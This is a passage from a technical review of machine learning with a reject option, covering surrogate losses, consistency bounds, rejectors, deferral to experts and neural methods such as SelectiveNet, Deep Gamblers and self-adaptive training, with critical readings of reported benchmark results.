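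They compared the double ramp loss with Grandvalet and colleagues' double hinge loss on two artificial and two real datasets, for rejection costs (d) from 0.05 to 0.5. The double ramp loss gained most on artificial data with 10% of the labels flipped. At d = 0.3, its average cost was 0.148, against 0.197 for the double hinge loss. The gap was larger at d = 0.5 (0.136 against 0.297), where neither method rejected anything, so on these data the double ramp loss was mainly better at ordinary classification with bad labels. On the other artificial dataset, the double hinge loss had the lower cost at every d from 0.15 to 0.3.

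Manwani and colleagues also state that their classifier always rejects less, but their tables contradict this. At d = 0.2, it rejected 51% of the second artificial dataset, compared with 40% for the double hinge loss. On recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, the figures were 38% and 30%.

Their results on radar data from the ionosphere raise doubts about the tuning of the double hinge classifier. Its cost rose from 0.040 to 0.047 when d fell from 0.2 to 0.1, although lowering d should never raise the best achievable cost. The classifier trained for d = 0.2 rejected 17.4% of the inputs and was right on 99.4% of the rest. At d = 0.1, the same classifier would have had a cost of about 0.022, lower than both the double hinge classifier trained for d = 0.1 (0.047) and the double ramp classifier (0.027).

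Shah and Manwani (2019), in *Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive Linear Programming*, later supplied the missing theory by proving that Chow's rule minimises the expected double ramp loss and that the excess cost is at most the excess double ramp loss. They also developed a sparse version, trained by solving a series of linear programs, and tested it on five real datasets. Its cost was lower than that of a plain SVM with a tuned threshold on four datasets and similar on the fifth. It did better than the double hinge loss on two and similarly on three. With 10% to 30% of the training labels flipped, it did better than both methods at high rejection costs but tended to reject more at low ones.

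The experiments with the double ramp loss are better evidence for training a classifier to reject than those with the double hinge loss, but they do not isolate the benefit of that training. The double ramp loss also limits the influence of bad labels, as does a ramp loss without a reject option. Neither paper tested a classifier trained with an ordinary ramp loss and given a rejection threshold afterwards.

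## Which losses work with many classes or a separate rejector?

A classifier that reads capital letters must distinguish 26 classes, but the sign of a single score can separate only two. The usual extension gives each class k its own score u_k and chooses the class with the highest score. Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, proved that two existing hinge losses for this setting lead to Chow's rule at d = 1/2, provided that the classifier uses a different decision rule instead of always choosing the highest-scoring class.

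The Crammer–Singer loss compares the score of the true class y with that of its strongest rival:

max(0, 1 + max_{j≠y} u_j − u_y).

The one-versus-all hinge loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. It adds up max(0, 1 − u_y) for the true class and max(0, 1 + u_j) for every other class j.

Neither loss is Bayes-consistent for ordinary classification with more than two classes. Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. If the first class gets a score of 1 and the others get 0, the Crammer–Singer loss is 0 when the first class is correct and 2 when it is not, so the expected loss is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. If all scores are 0, the loss is 1 whichever class is correct, and no other scores do better. Training therefore ends in a three-way tie, and a classifier that must answer has to pick a label arbitrarily. With a reject option, the tie can count as an abstention,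 which is the correct decision at d = 1/2 because Chow's rule then predicts a label only if its probability is above one half.

With the Crammer–Singer loss, Ramaswamy and colleagues' classifier predicts a class only if the highest score beats the second highest by more than a threshold τ between 0 and 1. With the one-versus-all loss, the highest score itself must exceed a threshold between −1 and 1. Both losses have linear bounds on the excess risk, which are tightest at a threshold of 1/2 for Crammer–Singer and 0 for one-versus-all.

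Smaller rejection costs need different weights. The one-versus-all loss then weights the term for the true class by d and the terms for the other classes by 1 − d. If every class has a score of −1, the expected loss is 2d. Raising the score of class k to +1 changes the expected loss to 2(1 − p_k), where p_k is the probability of class k. These values are twice the true costs of abstaining and of answering k, and the double hinge loss works by the same principle. With two classes, the reweighted losses reduce to Bartlett and Wegkamp's.

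The proofs cover only d up to 1/2. In that range at most one class can have a probability above 1 − d, so the classifier can check each class against this limit separately. At d = 0.7 the limit is 0.3, and two of the three classes in the example exceed it. The classifier would then also have to determine which of the two is more probable, and Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that this makes the problem fundamentally harder.

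They also found a loss that needs far fewer scores. It gives each class a code of +1s and −1s with log₂(K) digits, where K is the number of classes, so four classes need two scores and 1,000 classes need ten. If s_j is digit j of the true class's code, the loss at d = 1/2 is

max(0, 1 − min_j s_j u_j),

the ordinary hinge loss for the worst digit. The classifier abstains if any score is too close to zero, and otherwise reads off the class from the signs. Ordinary classification with K classes needs at least K − 1 scores for a consistent convex surrogate, so the reject option makes the problem easier in this respect. The classifier no longer has to identify the most probable class when none has a majority.

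On six public datasets with 4 to 26 classes, Ramaswamy and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three methods rejected the same share of inputs. With 20% rejected, the one-versus-all loss had the lowest error on four datasets and was within 0.1 percentage points of the lowest on the other two. The binary-code loss usually came close and was much faster, taking 6,786 seconds on the largest dataset, compared with 23,709 for the one-versus-all loss and 47,974 for the Crammer–Singer loss. They trained every classifier for d = 1/2 and then moved the threshold to reach the other rejection rates, for which their theory gives no guarantee. They also left out the simplest alternative, a threshold on estimated class probabilities, which they note is consistent for every d.

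### Rejection as an extra class

Neural networks already have an output for each class, so a natural step is to add one more output for rejection. The classifier abstains when that output is the highest. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention*, derive a loss for this design by rewriting the true cost. Let 1[·] equal 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The cost of any decision is then

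1[decision ≠ y] + (1 − d)·1[decision ≠ reject] − (1 − d).

A correct answer gives 0, a wrong one gives 1, and an abstention gives 1 − (1 − d) = d. The last term is a constant, so training can ignore it. What remains looks like two ordinary classification losses, one with the true label as its target and one, with a weight of 1 − d, that has "reject" as its target. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for neural network classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the softmax output for the target class. Writing q for the network's outputs and substituting cross-entropy for both terms gives

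−log q_y − (1 − d)·log q_reject.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag introduced this loss in 2020 and proved that it is Bayes-consistent.

The proof is short. For an input with class probabilities p₁, …, p_K, the expected loss is

−Σ p_k log q_k − (1 − d)·log q_reject.

The outputs must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a tiny amount of output from one option to another cannot lower the loss, so the ratio of weight to output must be the same for all options. The outputs are therefore proportional to the weights p₁, …, p_K and 1 − d, which add up to 2 − d:

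q_k = p_k/(2 − d) and q_reject = (1 − d)/(2 − d).

Rejection has the highest output exactly when 1 − d is larger than every p_k, which is Chow's rule.

With class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and d = 0.2, the ideal outputs are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for rejection. Rejection has the largest output, so the classifier abstains and incurs a loss of 0.2, whereas answering would have an expected loss of 0.4. If the first class had a probability of 0.85, its output would be 0.47 and the classifier would answer.

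The ideal output for rejection depends only on d, so it is the same for every input. Only the class outputs indicate which inputs are difficult, and multiplying them by 2 − d recovers the class probabilities. In the ideal case, the extra class is therefore equivalent to rejecting inputs when an ordinary network's softmax confidence is below 1 − d. Any advantage of the extra class must come from its effect on an imperfect network trained on limited data.

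A possible disadvantage is that small errors in the logits can turn a safe answer into an abstention. For an input whose label is certain, the ideal outputs are 1/(2 − d) for the true class and (1 − d)/(2 − d) for rejection. At d = 0.05 these are 0.513 and 0.487, so the true class has only a narrow lead over rejection even on the easiest inputs.

Several groups have replaced the cross-entropy. Yuzhou Cao and co-authors showed in 2022 that any Bayes-consistent loss for ordinary multi-class classification can take its place. Nontawat Charoenphakdee and co-authors had taken a different route in 2021, which *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* describes as splitting the problem into binary problems with unequal error costs. If wrongly accepting a class costs 1 − d and wrongly turning it down costs d, accepting it is worthwhile exactly when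 its probability exceeds 1 − d. The reweighted one-versus-all hinge loss has the same weights, and Charoenphakdee's group proved consistency for a whole family of such losses. (Deep Gamblers trains its abstention output with a different loss.)

In 2023 Mozannar and co-authors found that the cross-entropy version lacks a property called realizable consistency. Even if the available set of models contains one that makes no errors and never needs to abstain, minimising the surrogate within that set may fail to find it. This is probably because the extra class changes the effect of scaling up the scores. In an ordinary network, scaling can push the cross-entropy towards zero on perfectly separable data. With the extra class, it drives q_reject towards zero and the second term towards infinity, so the loss does not favour the perfect model in the same way.

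### A separate rejector

All the methods so far derive the decision to abstain from scores that compete with each other or with a threshold. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, use two functions for two-class problems. The sign of a predictor h(x) gives the label, and the classifier abstains if a rejector r(x) is zero or negative. The true cost becomes

1[y·h(x) ≤ 0]·1[r(x) > 0] + d·1[r(x) ≤ 0].

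Thresholding a single score is the special case r(x) = |h(x)| − γ, with threshold γ. This is enough when the true class probabilities are known, but a restricted set of models may not contain a score that tracks the probability of error.

An example modeled on theirs shows how much this can matter. Let x be spread evenly between 0 and 10. Labels are coin flips below 4, always negative from 4 to 7, and always positive above 7. The rejection cost is d = 0.2, and the classifier and the rejector must both be linear. The best ordinary classifier is h(x) = x − 7, which is wrong on half the inputs below 4 and has an average cost of 0.20. Its confidence |x − 7| is lowest around 7, where it makes no errors, and highest near 0, where the labels are random. No threshold on this confidence brings the cost below 0.20. Choosing the line and threshold together reduces the cost to 0.14, by rejecting everything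 below 7 and never predicting the negative class. A separate rejector r(x) = x − 4 rejects only the inputs with coin-flip labels, which reduces the cost to 0.08.

An extra class would also solve this example, since it has its own linear score. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) describes a two-dimensional problem that an extra class cannot solve with linear scores. The points lie in a disc. Labels in the lower half are random, while in the upper half the class depends on whether a point is on the left or the right. A separate rejector and predictor can solve this with one horizontal and one vertical line. With an extra class, the rejection score would have to equal both the "left" and "right" scores along the horizontal line. Those two scores would then equal each other there, so the border between the two classes would be horizontal instead of vertical.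 Any predictor and rejector can be rewritten as an extra-class model, but the extra score is then the highest class score minus r(x), which is generally not linear. The problem should matter less for neural networks, which can represent such functions.

Cortes and colleagues replaced the two-function cost with a convex surrogate, the max-hinge loss:

max(1 + (r − y·h)/2, d·(1 − r/(1 − 2d)), 0).

The first term is large when the classifier accepts an input and h has the wrong sign, and the second is large when it rejects. At d = 0.2, the ideal values are h = ±2.6 and r = 0.6 for answering, and h = 0 and r = −0.96 for abstaining. The expected surrogate losses at these points are 2.6 times the expected true losses of the three decisions, so minimising the surrogate again gives Chow's rule. The excess true loss is at most the excess surrogate loss divided by (1 − d)(1 − 2d). This bound is about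 2 times the excess surrogate loss at d = 0.2 but 18 times at d = 0.45, so the guarantee weakens as abstaining becomes less useful.

They compared this method with the double hinge loss on seven small datasets, using polynomial and Gaussian kernels for both. The table shows their results at d = 0.25.

| Data | Cost, double hinge | Cost, separate rejector | Rejected, double hinge (%) | Rejected, separate rejector (%) |
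|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | 0.176 | 0.098 | 18.6 | 2.4 |
| Skin | 0.158 | 0.043 | 9.3 | 5.2 |
| Banknote | 0.061 | 0.030 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Haberman | 0.261 | 0.211 | 87.5 | 43.9 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.241 | 0.171 | 5.5 | 70.0 |
| Australian | 0.115 | 0.111 | 13.6 | 17.2 |
| Liver | 0.236 | 0.248 | 39.7 | 98.0 |

The separate rejector had a lower cost on six datasets, and five of these differences were statistically significant. On the skin data it reduced the cost by almost three quarters while rejecting fewer inputs, which suggests its predictor was also better. On the liver data it rejected nearly everything, and its cost of 0.248 is close to the 0.25 of a classifier that rejects every input.

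The reported cost of 0.171 on the Pima data is impossible, because rejecting 70% of the inputs gives a cost of 0.175 even without any errors. The other figures for that dataset imply a cost of about 0.218, which is still below the double hinge result. On the Haberman data, the double hinge classifier did worse than rejecting every input (0.261 against 0.25), which suggests poor tuning or too little data.

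Cortes and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by adjusting the double hinge threshold until both methods rejected equally often. On the Australian data, this raised the double hinge classifier's error from 8.1% to 34.9%, even though it rejected slightly more inputs. Raising a fixed classifier's threshold cannot have this effect, because it only removes accepted predictions. The results favour a separate rejector but are weak evidence of how much it helps. They also don't show how well a threshold on logistic regression with the same kernels would have done.

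### Why more classes cause trouble

In 2019, Chenri Ni and co-authors tried to extend the two-function approach to many classes. Mao and colleagues report that Ni's group found it very difficult to design a Bayes-consistent surrogate and left open whether one exists. Mao and colleagues then proved a negative result that explains the difficulty and found losses that avoid it.

The natural surrogate multiplies an ordinary multi-class loss ℓ by a factor that grows with r, and adds a penalty for rejecting. In its simplest form it is

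ℓ(h, x, y)·e^r + Ψ(d)·e^(−r),

where Ψ is some increasing function. Let E be the lowest expected value of ℓ for a given input. Setting the slope with respect to r to zero gives r = ½·log(Ψ(d)/E), so the ideal rejector accepts the input exactly when E is below Ψ(d). Chow's rule accepts it when the chance of error, 1 − max p_k, is below d. The two rules agree for every input and every d only if E = Ψ(1 − max p_k). In other words, the lowest expected loss may depend only on the probability of the top class.

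Cross-entropy fails this test because its lowest expected value, the entropy of the class probabilities, can differ between inputs with the same chance of error. The entropy is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and 0.95 for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The chance of error is 0.4 in both cases, so Chow's rule accepts both inputs or rejects both. A rejector trained with cross-entropy can accept one and reject the other because the remaining 0.4 is divided differently. This cannot happen with two classes, because the probability of the top class determines the other one.

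Mao and colleagues proved that no useful consistency bound exists for a loss that violates the condition, and that three known losses satisfy it. The simplest is the mean absolute error, 1 − q_y, whose lowest expected value is 1 − max p_k. The others are a hinge loss whose scores must add up to zero and a margin loss that levels off for large errors. All three are awkward for neural networks because the mean absolute error is hard to optimise, the hinge loss's constraint does not fit the softmax function, and the margin loss is not convex.

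Who answered the open question first depends on how the question is defined. Mohri, Andor and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor*, credit Charoenphakdee's group, whose method uses a specific family of rejectors. Mao and colleagues describe their losses as the first Bayes-consistent ones for a predictor and a rejector in the multi-class setting. Both statements can hold if the question requires a rejector that training can choose freely.

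Training in two stages avoids the restriction on ℓ. In the first stage, an ordinary network learns to classify, for instance with cross-entropy. In the second, the network stays fixed and the rejector learns from the network's errors by minimising

1[h(x) ≠ y]·e^r + d·e^(−r).

If the fixed network has a chance of error e on an input, the ideal rejector is r = ½·log(d/e), which is positive exactly when e < d. At d = 0.2, an input with a 5% chance of error gets r = 0.69, and one with a 40% chance gets −0.35. The rejector amounts to a second classifier that predicts whether the first one is wrong. The second-stage loss has to count actual errors, because using the first stage's cross-entropy instead would bring back the problem with the entropy.

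Held-out data is safer for training the rejector in the second stage, because a network that has memorised its training data makes almost no errors on that data for the rejector to learn from. Mohri and colleagues used this two-stage approach for decontextualisation, the task of rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense outside its passage. They had people label 2,000 examples of a fixed language model's rewrites as acceptable or not, and trained a rejector on such labels. When the goal was to halve the error rate, coverage was about 25% better than with the baselines and about 3% from the theoretical limit. Part of that gain may come from the extra labels, since a plain confidence threshold uses labels only to set one number.

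### Results on image datasets

Mao and colleagues tested extra-class and separate-rejector losses on three image datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they chose a rejection cost close to the network's lowest error rate. The table combines the results of their two papers. It shows average costs over three runs, in percent, and the cost of rejecting everything for comparison.

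| Method | SVHN (d = 0.03) | CIFAR-10 (d = 0.05) | CIFAR-100 (d = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, cross-entropy | 1.61 | 4.48 | 10.40 |
| Extra class, loss used by Cao's group | 2.16 | 3.62 | 14.99 |
| Separate rejector, one stage | 2.22 | 3.64 | 14.99 |
| Extra class, two stages | 0.93 | 3.22 | 9.54 |
| Separate rejector, two stages | 0.94 | 3.31 | 9.23 |
| Rejecting everything | 3.00 | 5.00 | 15.00 |

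Two-stage training had the lowest cost on every dataset, whether the rejector was a separate function or an extra score. Two of the one-stage methods had a cost of 14.99% on CIFAR-100, almost the same as the cost of rejecting every image. Both methods use Bayes-consistent losses, so their poor results must come from the optimisation, the model or the amount of data.

Mao and colleagues attribute the poor result for Cao's loss on CIFAR-100 to the number of classes, which appears in the bound for that loss but not in the one for cross-entropy. With 100 classes, the bound for Cao's loss is about five times as large. But a larger upper bound does not show that the loss actually performs worse. The number of classes also cannot explain why Cao's loss did worse than cross-entropy on SVHN but better on CIFAR-10, since both datasets have ten classes. Cao's loss lies between cross-entropy and the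 mean absolute error, so it may share some of the latter's optimisation problems.

The table has no row for an ordinary network with a threshold on its softmax confidence. Mao and colleagues omitted this baseline because Cao's group had found it inferior to the extra-class losses. That finding does not establish how this baseline compares with two-stage training, which begins with the same ordinary network. The results are therefore evidence against training the classifier and the rejection rule together, at least with these losses, but they do not show that a learned rejector is better than a threshold.

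### What an H-consistency bound guarantees

For the extra-class cross-entropy, Mao and colleagues prove that every model h in a given set H satisfies

C(h) − C*(H) + M_C ≤ √( 2(2 − d)·[S(h) − S*(H) + M_S] ).

Here C is the expected cost, S is the expected surrogate loss, and the asterisk marks the lowest value any model in H achieves. The two M terms are minimizability gaps. The theorem requires that the scores can take any value at any single input and do not depend on how the classes are numbered. Linear models and the usual neural networks meet both conditions.

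A minimizability gap is the lowest expected loss of any single model in H, minus the expected loss if one could pick the best model in H separately for each input. Suppose half of all inputs certainly belong to class A and half to class B, but every model in H must give all inputs the same scores. At d = 0.2, the best single model rejects every input, for an expected abstention loss of 0.2. Picking a model for each input would reduce this loss to 0, so M_C = 0.2. The same calculation for the surrogate loss gives M_S = log 2, or 0.69. For the best single model, the right side of the bound is then √(3.6 × 0.69) = 1.58. The abstention loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is correct but uninformative.

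The gaps disappear if H contains every function. For a real network they are unknown, because computing them requires the true class probabilities, and Mohri and colleagues note that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise them. In this theorem, the gap is no smaller than the approximation error, the full shortfall of H compared with unrestricted functions, although Mao and colleagues stress that minimizability gaps can be smaller. If the scores can take any value at a single input, the best choice for each input is already the unrestricted optimum, so the gap equals the approximation error. The bound then no longer involves H. The excess cost over Chow's rule is at most √(2(2 − d) × excess surrogate loss), where the excess surrogate loss is measured against the best of all functions.

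Even without a gap, the square root means that a useful guarantee requires a very small excess surrogate loss. At d = 0.05, an excess surrogate loss of 0.01 guarantees only that the cost is within 0.20 of the optimum, which is four times the cost of rejecting everything. Guaranteeing an excess cost of at most 0.01 would require an excess surrogate loss below 0.00003. The bound for two-stage training has one term for each stage. The second term divides the rejector's excess loss by d, so a small rejection cost weakens that guarantee too.

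These bounds also depend on the expected surrogate loss on new data, which we cannot observe. Mao and colleagues extend the cross-entropy bound to finite training sets by adding a term for the complexity of H, which measures how well its models can fit random noise. This complexity is very large for networks that can memorise arbitrary labels, so the extended bound gives little information about them. The bound also assumes that training finds the minimum of the surrogate loss on the training set. In practice, the CIFAR-100 results show that training with a consistent loss can produce a classifier that is far from useful.

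The theory does not cover distribution shift. Cortes and colleagues explicitly assume that training and test data come from the same fixed distribution, and the later bounds also average both losses over a single distribution. If only the mix of inputs changes, Chow's rule stays optimal because it depends only on the class probabilities for each input, but a trained model may still get much worse. Suppose its excess surrogate loss of 0.01 comes entirely from 1% of the inputs, each with an excess of 1. If such inputs make up half of the data after deployment, the average excess rises to 0.5 and the bound no longer rules out any value of the abstention loss. If the class probabilities for a given input also change, even a perfectly trained rejector follows the wrong rule.

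### From abstaining to choosing a model

Since 2023, much of the theory has shifted to systems that pass difficult inputs to another model or a person. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (January 2025) treats abstention as the special case with one expert and a constant cost. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (Liu, Regol and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2025 researchers had found losses for several experts that are both Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent and have H-consistency bounds. These losses therefore close, in theory, the gap that Mozannar's group found in 2023, for both one-stage and two-stage training.

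Liu and colleagues consider a system in which all the classifiers are trainable, together with a router that decides which of them handles each input. The cost of a decision is 1 for an error plus a fixed price c for the chosen classifier. Abstention corresponds to an additional classifier that is always right and has a price of d. For K classes, with scores v_k that add up to zero, their loss for a single classifier is

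Σ_{k≠y} max(0, v_k + 1/(K − 1)) + (K/(K − 1))·c.

Its lowest expected value is K/(K − 1) times the true expected cost, so it depends only on the top class's probability and the price. Cross-entropy lacks this property. The full loss averages these values over the classifiers, weighted by the router's probability of choosing each. With T classifiers, the excess cost is at most T(K − 1) times the excess surrogate loss. This bound is linear rather than a square root, but its factor is 198 for two classifiers and 100 classes.

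Liu and colleagues favour joint training, citing experiments in which it improved accuracy for a given number of examples. Two-stage training did better in the image results, but the settings differ. In a system with several trainable models, each can specialise in the inputs that the router sends to it. With plain abstention, the rejected inputs go to a person or a further test that training cannot improve. Joint training can then help only by letting the classifier neglect inputs it will reject, and a large network probably gains little from that.

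They also warn that a router can need more labelled data than the classifiers themselves, and they propose using unlabelled data to correct the router after training. A learned rejector for an accurate network probably also needs a lot of labelled data, because it learns mainly from the network's mistakes. A network with a 3% error rate makes only 300 mistakes in 10,000 held-out examples.

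## How do neural networks decide when to abstain?

The simplest method is to have an ordinary network abstain when its softmax confidence falls below a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) studied this method under the name softmax response, and it remains the baseline that every trained method has to beat. To get 80% coverage, an engineer runs the trained network on held-out inputs, which don't need labels, and picks the threshold that 20% of the confidence scores fall below.

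In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) bound how far the true coverage can be from the target when the threshold is set on held-out inputs. With n inputs, the difference is at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, which is about 2 percentage points for 5,000 inputs and δ = 0.05. The network must not have trained on these inputs. When Geifman and El-Yaniv set the threshold on the CIFAR-10 training images for a target coverage of 75%, coverage on the test images was only 64%, presumably because the network was more confident about images it had already seen.

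### SelectiveNet and its three heads

The argument for training a network to abstain is that if it will answer only 80% of its inputs, training should focus on those. Geifman and El-Yaniv compare it to a student who must answer five of ten exam questions, one per topic, and studies only the five easiest topics. Their network, SelectiveNet, learns to classify and to select at the same time, for a coverage c chosen in advance.

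A shared body of layers feeds three output heads. The prediction head f gives the class probabilities. The selection head g gives a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence score. The auxiliary head h also predicts the class, but only during training. The loss is

α·[R(f, g) + λ·max(0, c − φ)²] + (1 − α)·R(h).

Here φ is the average of g over the training examples, R(h) is the average cross-entropy of the auxiliary head, and R(f, g) is a weighted average of the prediction head's losses ℓᵢ:

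R(f, g) = Σ g(xᵢ)ℓᵢ / Σ g(xᵢ).

Dividing by the sum of the weights prevents the network from reducing its loss by shrinking all the selection values together. The slope of R(f, g) with respect to a selection value g(xᵢ) is (ℓᵢ − R(f, g)) / Σ g(xⱼ), so training lowers g on examples whose loss is above the current weighted average and raises it on the others. As the hard examples drop out, the average falls and more examples end up above it, so the network would keep only the few easiest examples if nothing counteracted this.

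The coverage penalty discourages the network from abstaining more often than the target allows. Geifman and El-Yaniv set λ to 32, so with a target of 0.8, an average selection value of 0.7 adds 0.32 to the bracket and a value of 0.79 adds only 0.003. Early in training, before the network has learned useful features, it could settle on the wrong 80% of the examples and overfit to them. The auxiliary head helps prevent this by giving every example the same weight, so the shared layers keep learning from all of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv weighted both halves of the loss equally (α = 0.5) without tuning.

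SelectiveNet's training penalty controls coverage only roughly. A model trained for 75% coverage classified 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, so the selection head also needs a threshold set on held-out data.

SelectiveNet is trained separately for each coverage because c appears in the loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested using one network at several coverages, and the results don't fit the exam analogy well. A network trained for 80% coverage and then given a new threshold had an error rate of 2.40% at 90% coverage and 0.34% at 70%, compared with 2.43% and 0.32% for the networks trained for those coverages. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% did slightly better than the one trained for 80% (0.79% against 0.86%). Error rose noticeably only when the training coverage was far from the coverage used. Little of any gain SelectiveNet has over the baseline therefore comes from specialising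 in one coverage.

### Deep Gamblers and the price of a bet

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, add one extra output for abstaining and train it with a loss borrowed from betting. A gambler at a horse race splits his money among K horses and may keep some of it. The winning horse pays o times the stake. If he bets a share q_k on each horse k and keeps q_reject, then after horse y wins he has o·q_y + q_reject. Over many races, his money grows fastest if he maximises the average logarithm of this amount. Dividing by o changes the logarithm only by a constant, which gives the loss

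−log(q_y + q_reject/o).

If the gambler keeps nothing, this is ordinary cross-entropy.

The payoff o controls how readily the network abstains. Below 1, every bet loses money, so the best strategy is to keep everything. Above K, the gambler profits by spreading his money evenly over all K classes, so he never keeps any. Between these limits, if one class has probability p and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others, the best strategy is to bet (op − 1)/(o − 1) on the leading class and keep the rest, or to keep everything if p is at most 1/o. At o = 2.2, the gambler keeps 18% of his money when p = 0.9, 73% when p = 0.6, and all of it when p is below 0.45. At o = 6, he keeps 48% when p = 0.6.

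The amount kept does not always reflect the chance of error, though. Suppose an image shows a cat with probability 0.6 and a dog with probability 0.4. At o = 2.2, betting half the money on each animal returns 1.1 times the stake whichever is correct, which is more than keeping it would. The best strategy is therefore to keep nothing, even though predicting "cat" would be wrong 40% of the time. An ideal network trained this way would accept this image before one with a 90% chance of a correct answer. CIFAR-10 contains both cats and dogs, and the payoff that worked best there was 2.2.

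Liu and colleagues argue that their loss helps mainly by giving the network a better internal representation of the data. They don't regard the abstention output as the core of their method, since the best amount to keep can be calculated from the class probabilities without any training. Their results on a two-class dataset of cats and dogs fit this view. The best payoff there was 2, at which betting fifty pence on each animal always returns a pound, the same as keeping the pound. The loss then gives no particular reason to abstain, yet the network did considerably better than the baseline.

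A low payoff can also make a network learn to abstain on every input, as happened on CIFAR-10 with payoffs below 6.3. An untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so abstaining probably gives a lower loss than predicting a class at the start of training. Liu and colleagues avoided this by training with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data and then switching to their loss.

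### Self-adaptive training

Deep Gamblers uses the same payoff for every example and gives the network no information about which examples are hard. In *Self-Adaptive Training*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020) take that information from the network's own predictions. They developed the method for data with wrong labels, after observing that a network learns useful patterns before it starts to memorise errors.

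Each training example has a target t, which begins as its label, with a value of 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. After an initial period, every pass through the data moves the target towards the network's current prediction p:

t ← 0.9·t + 0.1·p.

The value 0.9 is their default for data with wrong labels. If the network keeps giving the labelled class a probability of 0.1, the target for that class falls from 1 to 0.41 after ten passes and to 0.21 after twenty. The running average smooths out fluctuations in the predictions and can eventually outweigh a wrong label. With 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels corrupted, the final targets indicated the true class for 94.6% of the images.

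For abstention, Huang and colleagues add an extra output and minimise

−t_y·log q_y − (1 − t_y)·log q_reject,

where t_y is the target for the labelled class. An image that the network learns easily keeps a target near 1, and its loss is almost ordinary cross-entropy. An image that the network keeps getting wrong has a low target, and most of its loss then rewards abstaining. The extra-class cross-entropy, by contrast, pushes every example towards rejection with the same weight, 1 − d.

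*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) explains that the initial period lets the network learn the original classes before it begins to learn abstention. This period can be long, and Rabanser and Papernot used ordinary cross-entropy for the first half of training. After that, a single run produces a network for every coverage, with almost no extra computation.

### What the first experiments found

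The table shows the percentage of errors among accepted images in the original papers.

| Data | Coverage (%) | Softmax threshold | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 6.79 | 6.79 | 6.12 | 6.05 |
| | 95 | 4.55 | 4.16 | 3.49 | 3.37 |
| | 90 | 2.89 | 2.43 | 2.19 | 1.93 |
| | 80 | 1.05 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| | 70 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
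| Cats vs. Dogs | 100 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| | 90 | 1.10 | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| | 80 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| SVHN | 100 | 3.21 | 3.21 | 3.24 | – |
| | 90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.76 | – |
| | 80 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.51 | – |

Every trained method beat the softmax threshold at 80% and 90% coverage, often by a wide margin. Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network 100 times with random units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. It was no better than the softmax threshold on CIFAR-10 (2.92% error against 2.89% at 90% coverage), even though it requires 100 times as much computation per image.

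These figures are not fully independent, because the two later papers copied the softmax column from a single set of experiments in 2019. The networks in the last two columns were also more accurate before rejecting any images, at least on CIFAR-10 and on the cats and dogs. The error counts for CIFAR-10 can be reconstructed from its 10,000 test images. Rejecting 1,000 of them removed 419 errors with the softmax threshold, 415 with Deep Gamblers and 431 with self-adaptive training. The networks trained with the latter two methods ended up with fewer errors largely because they had made about 70 fewer before rejection. They also caught a larger share of their errors (68% and 71%, against 62%), so their ranking was probably somewhat better too. The same calculation isn't possible for SelectiveNet, because Geifman and El-Yaniv don't report how often the networks trained for lower coverages err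 when they answer everything.

At low coverage, the methods differ by only a handful of errors. On CIFAR-10 at 70% coverage, SelectiveNet made 7 fewer errors than the softmax threshold in 7,000 accepted images. On the cats and dogs dataset at 80% coverage, self-adaptive training made 6 errors and Deep Gamblers made 18.

An early re-test in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) gave different results. It compared coverage at fixed error rates. At an error rate of about 1% on CIFAR-10, the softmax threshold covered 67.2% of the images, Deep Gamblers 66.4% and SelectiveNet 64.5%. The softmax threshold also had the highest coverage of the three at about 2% and 0.5%. On SVHN the order changed with the error rate, and at 0.5% both trained methods covered more than the threshold did. The paper was also testing its own competing method, which covered the most in every case, but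 there is no obvious reason why it would favour the softmax threshold over the other two.

### Predicting the probability of the true class

A network can be trained to abstain without changing the classifier. *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) starts from a weakness of softmax confidence, which is the largest output even when that output belongs to the wrong class. If a network gives a picture of a cat 0.90 for "dog" and 0.08 for "cat", its confidence is 0.90. The true class's probability, 0.08, would have revealed the error.

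With K classes, a true-class probability above 1/2 guarantees that the prediction is correct, because no other class can be higher. A value below 1/K guarantees that the prediction is wrong, because some other class must be above 1/K. Between 1/K and 1/2 the prediction can be correct or wrong, but Corbière and colleagues found that the values for correct and wrong predictions overlapped very little on CIFAR-10.

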